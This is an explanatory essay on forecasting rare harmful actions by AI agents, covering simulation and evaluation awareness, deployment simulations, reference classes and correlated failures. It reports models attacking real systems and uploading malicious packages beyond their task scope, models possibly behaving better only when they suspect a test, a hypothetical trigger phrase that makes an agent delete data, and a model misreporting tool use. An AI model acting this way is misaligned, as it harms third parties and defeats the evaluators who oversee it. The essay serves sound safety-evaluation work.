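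One proposal is to train the model itself so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the forecast's average squared error about 60-fold. But the training included strong attacks of the same kind as the later test, so it offers little protection against kinds of input nobody has thought of.

### A trigger that the test never includes

Suppose two agents behave identically, except that the second always deletes the volume when it sees a certain phrase. The phrase occurs in one situation out of 100,000. An evaluator tests both agents in the same 1,000 situations and forecasts what they will do in a million. If the phrase occurs in a share $\varepsilon$ of situations, the chance that it is missing from $m$ test situations but present among $n$ later ones is

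$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big],$$

which is 99% here. In that case, all 1,000 scores are the same for both agents, and so is the fitted line. Suppose it puts one situation in 100 at $10^{-20}$ or higher and one in 1,000 at $10^{-16}$ or higher.

| | Agent without the trigger | Agent with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | 6 in a billion | 6 in a billion |
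| True highest elicitation probability in use | about 6 in a billion | 100% |
| Expected deletions in a million situations | less than 0.000001 | 10 |

The ten highest scores contain no trace of the phrase, so measuring each elicitation probability more precisely or choosing a better curve wouldn't help. The agent's internal activations might contain a trace, as Hilton hopes is true of the model that waits for 2032. Updating the forecast during deployment wouldn't give a warning, since the scores would look normal until the first deletion. A test of 300,000 situations would have a 95% chance of including the phrase, but the evaluator would then see the deletion directly and wouldn't need a forecast.

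## Whether simulated behaviour predicts real behaviour

In the last example, the test left out a phrase that the agent encounters in real use. A test can also contain something that real use lacks, such as signs that it is a test. An agent that notices these signs may act differently, in which case the estimated rate describes only its behaviour in tests.

A model shows simulation awareness when it reasons that its surroundings or tool results aren't real. This can make harmful actions more common, because a model that thinks a database is imaginary has less reason not to delete it. In the same run, a model can also show evaluation awareness, which means it reasons that someone is testing its conduct. This tends to make harmful actions rarer.

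### A mixture of two rates

Let $a$ be the share of simulated runs in which the model takes its situation for a test. Let $p_T$ be its failure rate in those runs and $p_R$ its failure rate in the others. The measured rate is then

$$m = a\,p_T + (1-a)\,p_R.$$

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of simulated runs as simulations and behaves perfectly in them, but deletes the production volume in 10% of the runs it believes are real. The measured deletion rate is 1%. In real use, if nothing makes the agent suspect a simulation, the rate is 10%. A million simulated runs would reduce the margin of error to about 0.02 percentage points, but the measured rate would still be a tenth of the real one.

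Simulation can also overstate the real rate. Another agent might conclude in half of the simulated runs that the volume is fake. If it deletes the volume in 20% of those runs, because nothing seems to be at stake, and in 0.1% of the others, the measured rate is about 10%. The rate in real use is only 0.1% if the agent always recognises real volumes as real.

If the model recognises every simulated run, $a$ is 1 and the measured rate is $p_T$. The measured rate then doesn't depend on the other rate, so any value of the other rate from 0 to 100% fits the results equally well, however many runs there are.

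When $a$ is below 1, $p_R$ can't exceed $m/(1-a)$, where $m$ is the measured rate. If the measured rate is 1%, the limit is 2% when the model recognises half of the runs and 10% when it recognises 90%. When it recognises 99%, the limit is 100%, so the measured rate no longer constrains $p_R$.

Models sometimes take real use for a test too, as Mythos 5 did when it called a real maintainer a "persona". If this happens in a share $b$ of real runs, the real failure rate is $r = b\,p_T + (1-b)\,p_R$, and the error of the simulation is

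$$m-r=(a-b)(p_T-p_R).$$

The error disappears if the model is suspicious equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change what it does. An evaluator can therefore try to make the simulation so realistic that $a$ is close to $b$, or try to measure how much suspicion matters. (All this assumes that the simulation is otherwise accurate. A simulated hosting provider that never asks for confirmation would distort the rate even for an agent that suspects nothing.)

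### How often models noticed

In AISI's hundred simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for both kinds of awareness. The reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's rollouts, 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and less than 10% of each other model's. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed attack because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results.

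Most models also considered, in a majority of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. This was reasonable, because real cybersecurity exercises often contain imitations of public websites. Every model except Astra said the services were real more often than it said they were simulated. Many runs contained both statements at different points, so they don't clearly belong to either part of the mixture.

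Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of its conduct, not its skill) in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure is too low if the model recognised tests without writing that it had, and the 45% figure is too high if the question itself prompted the idea. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises both problems and describes a model trained to output a marker when it recognises a test but not mention the test in its reasoning, so that researchers can check their measurements against a known answer.

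For Mythos 5, this uncertainty hardly affects the main conclusion. The model attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of rollouts. Even if it recognised the test in 45% of rollouts and made the attempt in all of those, it must also have made the attempt in at least 27% of the rest.

### Better aligned or more aware

The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of rollouts and Opus 5.5 in none, but both were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. They may have become less willing to attack strangers, or better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because either would reduce attacks in the simulation.

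The mixture formula shows what the second explanation requires. Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacked in 60% of the runs it believed were real, matching Mythos 5's rate, and never attacked when it suspected a test. Its overall attack rate would be 0.3% only if it suspected a test in 99.5% of runs. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the other 10% could be at most 3%, which would be a large improvement on 60%.

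Suspicion in nearly every run is less extreme than it sounds, because the model would have to be suspicious only at the moment of temptation. It could work for hours without considering the purpose of the exercise, then become suspicious when it finds that a stranger's project is the only way forward left.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models could have learned to evade detection. It thinks that ruling this out takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't usually have before a release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise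 the evaluation.

### Why an attack on a simulated target still counts

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that GPT-6 Astra's attacks were outside the scope of its task even in the simulated world, so correctly identifying the targets as fake did not justify them. Astra's reasoning also contained other excuses. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), it often considered the scope of the exercise before attacking and sometimes concluded that the forbidden targets were within it.

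The defence also works only for a model that can tell real situations from simulated ones. Mythos 5 got this wrong in AISI's original test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in real internal use. If an agent mistook 0.76% of real situations for simulated ones, and destroyed data in half of the situations it took for simulated, it would destroy real data in about one real situation in 260. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

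Anthropic's experience supports this advice. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into real systems during tests, and attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. Anthropic's September assessment withdrew that explanation as too reliant on the models' own statements.

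In one run examined in the assessment, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The investigators showed each tool output from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as coming from a real system in only about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the signs of a real system, but didn't conclude that it was in one while pursuing its task. An agent that reasons like this in a simulation may well reason the same way in real use.

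Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this biases its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

### Whether the belief makes a difference

Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but called the people bots or actors. It never caused severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

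This looks like strong evidence that the model is harmless when it believes its surroundings are real, unless the model decides to attack first and then adopts the belief that they aren't real as an excuse. In that case, removing the belief might not prevent the attack.

Anthropic tested this by editing the PyPI run and replaying it from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When the edits added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an outright statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

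Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, reacted to different information. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years lowered its rate of action against the target only from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack.

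In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), one sentence announcing an alignment test made all 20 models less willing to start a war. It also changed how much weight they gave to different strategic facts, so an evaluator couldn't correct for the effect by adding a constant. The models were answering questions, though, and AISI's replays showed that a model's answers can differ from its actions.

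*Value Leakage* (2026) uses the same kind of announcement to check whether models had already recognised a test. If a model gave biased answers because it had silently recognised the test, telling it about the test should change nothing. The announcement had an effect, so the paper concludes that silent recognition is an unlikely cause of the bias. However, this check can't rule out that a model recognises the test in some runs and not in others.

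Telling a model that it is being tested gives a fair estimate of $p_T$. Estimating $p_R$ is harder, because a model told that it isn't being tested doesn't always believe it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models whose instructions said they were talking to real users still indicated that they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time, because the style of the prompts revealed the test.

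This work has not produced a general correction for test awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which artificially raising or lowering test awareness changed models' behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites another in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect of test awareness for each model and each kind of harmful action.

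### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to remove the signs of a test by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified conversations between users and an earlier model, picked user messages uniformly at random, and had the new model respond to each one with the preceding conversation as context. A grader model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misconduct, and the share of responses with each kind was the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers checked the forecasts by applying the same grader to real conversations.

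The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of response | Earlier model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
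|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across three releases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got the direction right in seven.

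For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the earlier model, did about as well overall as the simulation. It was more accurate for nine of the 20 kinds of misconduct, and the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the important cases, but nobody knows which they are until after the release.

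The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' messages. An accurate simulation should have reproduced the model's real rates, but this one didn't for the behaviours with the worst forecasts. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of these large errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in conversations between the earlier model and the new one.

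The simulated conversations hid the signs of a test well. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary evaluations, where it often noticed the task's format. Explicit reasoning about an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, within a factor of 2.6 of that rate in simulated ones, and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs from ordinary alignment tests. In the mixture formula, $a$ and $b$ are therefore nearly equal, so awareness of being tested can't cause much error even if it strongly affects the model's behaviour.

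Simulation still can't reliably measure very rare actions. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Unfamiliar kinds of misconduct must be even more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues calculated that their search of about 700,000 responses could reliably find new kinds that occurred at least once in 35,000, assuming that the search detected anything that appeared ten times.

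One suggestion is to sample dangerous conversations more often and reweight the results, as in importance sampling. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that arise only because a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

Outside evaluators usually can't get recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but estimates with that much error are still useful for rough comparisons. WildChat contains only chats, however, and there may be no equally good public record of agents working with access to valuable data.

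### Making simulated tools convincing

An agent needs tools to delete anything, and tools are hard to simulate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents before they meet customers. In the simulation, tools that can make changes return invented responses, so lasting changes and side effects aren't tested. This works well for catching faulty tool calls but poorly for finding out what happens after a deletion.

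Williams and colleagues tried to make such simulations more realistic, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A language model simulated the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only connections to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

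This is impressive, but the model that did the guessing was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger one might notice more. In AISI's scenarios, each newer OpenAI model called its tool results fabricated more often than the one before. The original run also helps the simulator less once the new model acts differently from the earlier one. This includes any harmful action that the earlier model never took, so the simulation may be least reliable for the actions the evaluator most needs to predict.

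OpenAI has continued to use the method, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it found about half as many serious problems with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's scenarios, however, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right, because a model can be safer on average but more dangerous in a rare situation, and ordinary coding rarely resembles a hacking challenge in which every permitted approach has failed.

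The simulator's design affects the measured rate even when the situations are similar. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs in Anthropic's hacking exercise, while its rate of attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios was 0.3%. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. It also warns that its simulator adapts to the model to bring out misconduct, which probably makes the rates higher than in an environment that doesn't adapt.

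### Searching records of real runs

Records of what agents have actually done avoid the problem of realism. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's original runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, as described in the third section, and found four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems.

That is about one incident in 120 million transcripts, but it isn't a failure rate, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything real. Anthropic's first scan covered only cybersecurity tests in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and the figure there was about one in 47,000. Calculating the failure rate at a decision point would require knowing how often models reached that point, including the times when they did nothing wrong.

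The search looked first for signs of internet access, so it might have missed an agent that destroyed data on a local machine. A model's excuses can also mislead a reviewer. In the PyPI run, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% once the investigators removed the model's reasoning.

Even a perfect search of the records can find only actions that the models had the chance to take. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the internet accessible. If the partner had configured the tests correctly, the records would have contained no such incidents, but the models would have been just as willing to attack.

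A reassuring record can also be due to luck. In one of the incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

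## Whether an unrepeatable catastrophe has a probability

Anthropic's research model stopped its attack in about 5.5% of replays, but the original run, in which it also stopped, happened only once. Some people would object that a single run can't have a 5.5% chance of stopping, because it has only one outcome. The objection seems stronger when the event is a catastrophe. Suppose an agent could delete a country's land registry along with every backup. This can happen at most once, so there is no series of deletions to count, and "one in a million" doesn't seem to be a fraction of anything.

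### Frequencies, propensities and degrees of belief

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes several accounts, which treat single events very differently.

On the frequency account, a probability is the share of cases in some class that have a given feature. John Venn, writing in 1876 about male and female births, held that "probability is nothing but that proportion". If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the share of heads, and so the probability of heads, is 0 or 1, however the coin was weighted. Likewise, the probability that the agent deletes the registry is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case.

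Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises replaced the actual cases with an infinite series and defined an outcome's probability as the value towards which its share of the series converges. Von Mises accepted that single cases then have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he understates the problem, because a million people don't form an infinite series either. Anyone who uses von Mises's account to dismiss the probability of a single catastrophe would also have to give up failure rates for large fleets of agents.

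The propensity account treats a probability as a physical set-up's tendency to produce an outcome. Charles Peirce compared a die's tendency to a person's habit and located it in the die. Karl Popper, who wanted to explain probabilities for single radium atoms, located it in the whole arrangement, including the throw. For an agent, the tendency to delete would belong to the model on Peirce's version, and to the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions on Popper's. The failure rate fits Popper's version better because it is always measured from a stated starting point.

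Propensity theorists disagree about whether single events have probabilities. Donald Gillies ties propensities to conditions that can be repeated to produce a long series of results. Ronald Giere allows a propensity on a single occasion, so the registry could have a one-in-a-million propensity to disappear this year. Gillies objects that nobody can test such a statement, and he is right in this case, because any value between 0 and 1 is compatible with the registry disappearing and with it surviving.

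On the third account, a probability is someone's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti measured it by betting prices. If you think 20 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the agent deletes the registry, your probability that it will is 20%. The event doesn't have to be repeatable. The main requirement is that your prices don't guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for a bet that the agent will delete the registry, and another 60 cents for a bet that it won't, pays $1.20 and receives $1 whatever happens.

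If probability means degree of belief, the catastrophe has one, but it can differ from person to person. An engineer who puts it at one in a billion and a critic who puts it at one in two can both be consistent. David Lewis's Principal Principle narrows the choice. It says that someone who knows the objective chance of an event, and has no further information about how it turns out, should believe in it to that degree. This helps only if the event has an objective chance. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) therefore argues that switching from one interpretation of probability to another doesn't solve the problem of individual cases, and that the real question is which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs.

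Decision-makers can rarely do without a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to get rough probabilities from expert judgment, because doing nothing also has consequences.

### Which cases to count

The obvious evidence about a single case is how often similar cases have turned out badly, but any case resembles others in countless ways, as Venn noticed, and each resemblance defines a different reference class. For example, the share of people who live to 80 differs between men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and one person can belong to all three classes.

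AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and six other models show how much the choice matters. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were by Mythos 5.

| Reference class | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| The six models other than Mythos 5 | 1 of 79 | 1% |
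| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |

All three shares are correct. For Mythos 5's next run, 21% seems a better forecast than 8% because it comes from a more specific class. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. However, narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the case in question. Two classes can also overlap without either being narrower. If Mythos 5 behaves badly in half of its runs with faulty instructions and in a tenth of its runs on a certain network, the rule gives no forecast for a run with both features unless someone has counted such runs.

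The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed a practical solution in 2009, which a University of Kent blog describes. He recommends choosing the class with the tools statisticians use to choose between models, mainly Akaike's Information Criterion:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L.$$

Here $k$ is the number of rates estimated and $L$ is the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting rates. Lower scores are better. One common rate for all seven of AISI's models scores about 71, while one rate for Mythos 5 and another for the rest scores about 59, so Mythos 5 should have its own class. Splitting its runs further by some irrelevant feature would lower the second term by about 1 on average but raise the first by 2. The criterion can therefore help rule out needless detail if each class contains enough cases. It can't be used to choose a class for the registry, because no class contains a comparable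 deletion.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, although statistics can't solve it for an individual case. If two forecasters disagree about thousands of decisions by agents, the outcomes will usually show who was closer. A disagreement about one registry may never be resolved, because its survival is consistent with both a 1% and a 0.001% chance of its loss.

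Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability, not just the frequency account, has some version of this problem. A propensity depends on which features of the set-up one includes, and a degree of belief depends on which evidence one takes into account. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so an event has a probability only given certain conditions. Stating the conditions makes a failure rate meaningful, but it doesn't settle which conditions to use for the decision at hand.

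### When earlier cases inform the next one

De Finetti found a way to use frequencies without assuming that single events have objective chances. An evaluator who runs three replays may think that "harm, no harm, no harm" is exactly as probable as the same results in either of the other orders. If this holds for every possible set of results, so that only the number of harmful replays matters and not their order, the replays are exchangeable for that evaluator. For a series that could continue forever, de Finetti proved that the probability of any particular sequence with $k$ harmful results in $n$ replays must then have the form

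$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

The evaluator's beliefs are the same as if each outcome were a draw, with replacement, from an urn of red and white balls in an unknown proportion $\theta$. The distribution $\mu$ describes the evaluator's beliefs about $\theta$. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) uses this picture and stresses that exchangeability expresses a person's information, not a physical property of the series. So someone who denies that a true failure rate exists can still reason as if there were one.

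*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that, under mild conditions, beliefs about $\theta$ also concentrate around the observed share of failures as the replays accumulate. In *The notion of subjective probability*, Galavotti holds that exchangeability connects frequency with degree of belief. It gives a person with a subjective probability a reason to take repetitions into account.

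Exchangeable replays aren't independent for an evaluator who doesn't know the failure rate, because each harmful result raises the probability the evaluator assigns to harm in the next replay. If the replays were independent with a known failure rate, a hundred harmful results wouldn't change that probability.

The series must also be able to continue indefinitely, as *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) emphasises. Suppose ten agents share access to the registry, and we are sure that exactly one will delete it but have no idea which. The ten outcomes are exchangeable, but after one deletion the chance of another falls to zero. Drawing a red ball from de Finetti's urn can never make another red ball less likely, so no such urn describes this case.

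Simulated and real decisions are often not exchangeable, for example because the agent may recognise a test. De Finetti's answer was partial exchangeability, which *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) describes as his way of reasoning by analogy. The evaluator treats decisions as interchangeable within each group, but not between the two. How much one group reveals about the other then depends on how similar the evaluator thinks they are.

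For example, an evaluator may be 90% confident that an agent's real failure rate equals its simulated rate, and expect a real rate of 5% if it doesn't. A million replays without a failure reduce the risk in the first case to almost nothing, but the second case still adds a 0.5% chance of failure (10% of 5%). If the evaluator expects the same simulated rates in both cases, a clean record is equally probable in both, so it leaves the 90% unchanged. Only evidence about real decisions, or about how well the simulation matches them, can change that confidence.

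### The decision repeats even if the world does not

An AI agent's decision to delete a country's land registry can be rerun any number of times in simulation, even though the country can lose the registry only once. Very few single events have probabilities that anyone can look up in advance, but the agent's token choices do. The computer calculates the probability of every possible next token before the decoder draws one, so these probabilities describe a real mechanism and not just someone's ignorance.

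The probability of the catastrophe by this route is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{action}\mid\text{state})\times P(\text{irreversible loss}\mid\text{action}).$$

Only the second factor, the probability that the action causes the catastrophe, concerns something that can't be repeated. It may be hard to estimate, since a permission error could stop the command or someone might have a forgotten copy of the data. But it can't exceed 1, so the catastrophe can't be more probable than the action.

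The first factor is acceptable on all the accounts above. A frequentist can extend the series of replays for as long as the budget lasts, and the reference class is unusually clear because every replay has the same model, text and settings. Gillies can accept it as a propensity because the set-up is repeatable. For someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, the replays are very nearly exchangeable, because nothing distinguishes one from another. The objection that a one-time event is not a draw from anything therefore fails for the decision, even if it holds for the event.

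### Where the repetition runs out

The reply assumes the policy is probabilistic. A model that always picks the most probable token has a failure rate of 0 or 1 in each exact state. Ordinary sampling also uses numbers from a deterministic generator. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users fix the generator's starting value for each request, so a model can give the same answer every time even above temperature zero. If that value is part of the state, every decision has a failure rate of 0 or 1.

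Lewis thought that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1, but Barry Loewer disagrees. The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster who doesn't know the starting value. De Finetti's 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, treats uncertainty about the future the same way as uncertainty about something we could compute but don't bother to.

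The exact state can include the size of the batch in which a server processes a request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is why models at temperature zero still vary. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally a different token. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

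On an ordinary server, whether an agent at temperature zero deletes the registry could depend on how many other customers are using the service. Its failure rate is an average over levels of traffic, and traffic during the test may differ from traffic when the agent makes the real decision. On a server with the fix, every replay gives the same result, so the evaluator learns no more from a thousand replays than from one. The evaluator can only get an informative rate by varying the situation, perhaps with different file names or differently worded instructions, and rewording alone can change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Someone has to decide which variations to include and how often each should occur, which is the reference class problem again.

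The state may also never have occurred, in which case a forecaster has to guess what a future agent will have read, which permissions it will have and what will have gone wrong by then. The forecaster can write a hundred plausible versions and measure the rate in each almost perfectly, but the replays can't show whether the real situation will resemble any of them.

A successful action can also change the conditions for every later decision. After one agent deletes a registry, other countries will probably revoke their agents' permissions, and later models may learn about the incident in training. A deletion followed by a harmless year is then more probable than a harmless year followed by a deletion, so the decisions are no longer exchangeable. An agent that disabled the people and systems overseeing it could end the series, since nobody would be left to put later agents in the same situation.

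### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting its customer's registry this year. The expected number of deletions is one, whether or not the copies fail independently. But the chance of at least one deletion depends heavily on how their failures are related.

| How the copies fail | Chance of at least one deletion | Average number of deletions if any occur |
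|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| Only in one year out of 100, when each copy has a 10% chance | 1% | 100 |
| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The 63% comes from the first section's formula for independent runs. In the last row, the chance of any failure is 630 times lower, but a failure would mean losing every registry at once. An operator who watches only for the first incident would judge the last arrangement by far the safest, and would probably see no incident for several centuries.

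Copies that are still working can help detect or repair the damage when others fail, so if one copy checks another's work, it matters whether they fail together. If each copy fails once in a thousand times, two independent copies both fail about once in a million times. If the two always fail together, they both fail once in a thousand times, and the second copy adds no protection.

Waymo's driverless taxis showed how a shared cause can stop many machines. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and some of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights, even in the middle of intersections, according to Fortune (2025). The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that it's safe to go. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) cites the company's statement that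 its cars handled 7,000 dark lights successfully. But Waymo received more requests for confirmation than it could answer, Smart Cities Dive reports, and the company told its fleet to pull over.

A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well, because the problem arose from many cars sending requests at the same time. Similarly, replaying one agent's decision could give the same rate, one in 1,000, for every row of the table. To tell the rows apart, an evaluator has to vary whatever the copies share, such as a software update or an overloaded service, and run many copies under each condition.

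Random sampling offers some protection against copies failing together. Copies with the same weights and the same text still make separate draws, so if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting its registry, the deletions are independent. If the operator sets the temperature to zero to make the copies more predictable, those given the same text will tend to either all delete their registries or all keep them. Even with random sampling, an input that makes deletion nearly certain will affect almost every copy that receives it.

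### When the estimate itself is the weakest part

A safety report might conclude that the chance of an agent deleting the registry is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should simply adopt such a figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe given that the report's reasoning is sound. Write $r$ for the report's figure, $f$ for the chance that its reasoning is flawed, and $r_f$ for the risk if it is. The full probability is then

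$$r\,(1-f)+r_f\,f.$$

With the figures from the third section, a 1% chance that the simulation is faulty and a risk of one in 1,000 in that case, the result is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.99+10^{-3}\times 0.01\approx 10^{-5},$$

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so halving the chance of a fault would halve the total. If the agent did delete the registry, the odds would be about 10,000 to one that the simulation had been faulty.

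Doubt about the argument behind an estimate becomes decisive when the estimate is much smaller than the chance of an error in that argument. The same doubt hardly matters for a common event, since it would change an estimate of 10% to 9.9%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist there had spoken of a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support by itself.

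Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an argument can fail. The background theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The theory can be right but the model too narrow. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The calculation can also be wrong, as when two teams working on a Mars spacecraft used different units. When an AI agent is judged by simulation, the assumption that it acts in simulations as it does in reality would be part of the theory, the simulator and the judge would be part of the model, and the importance weights would be part of the calculation.

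The chance of an error grows with the length of an argument. One safety estimate for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps, so a 0.01% chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

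That argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays throughout history. In 2005, five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who checks whether their planet has survived will find that it has, however dangerous such collisions are. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. But any record of AI use without a catastrophe has the same problem if the catastrophe would have left nobody to read the record.

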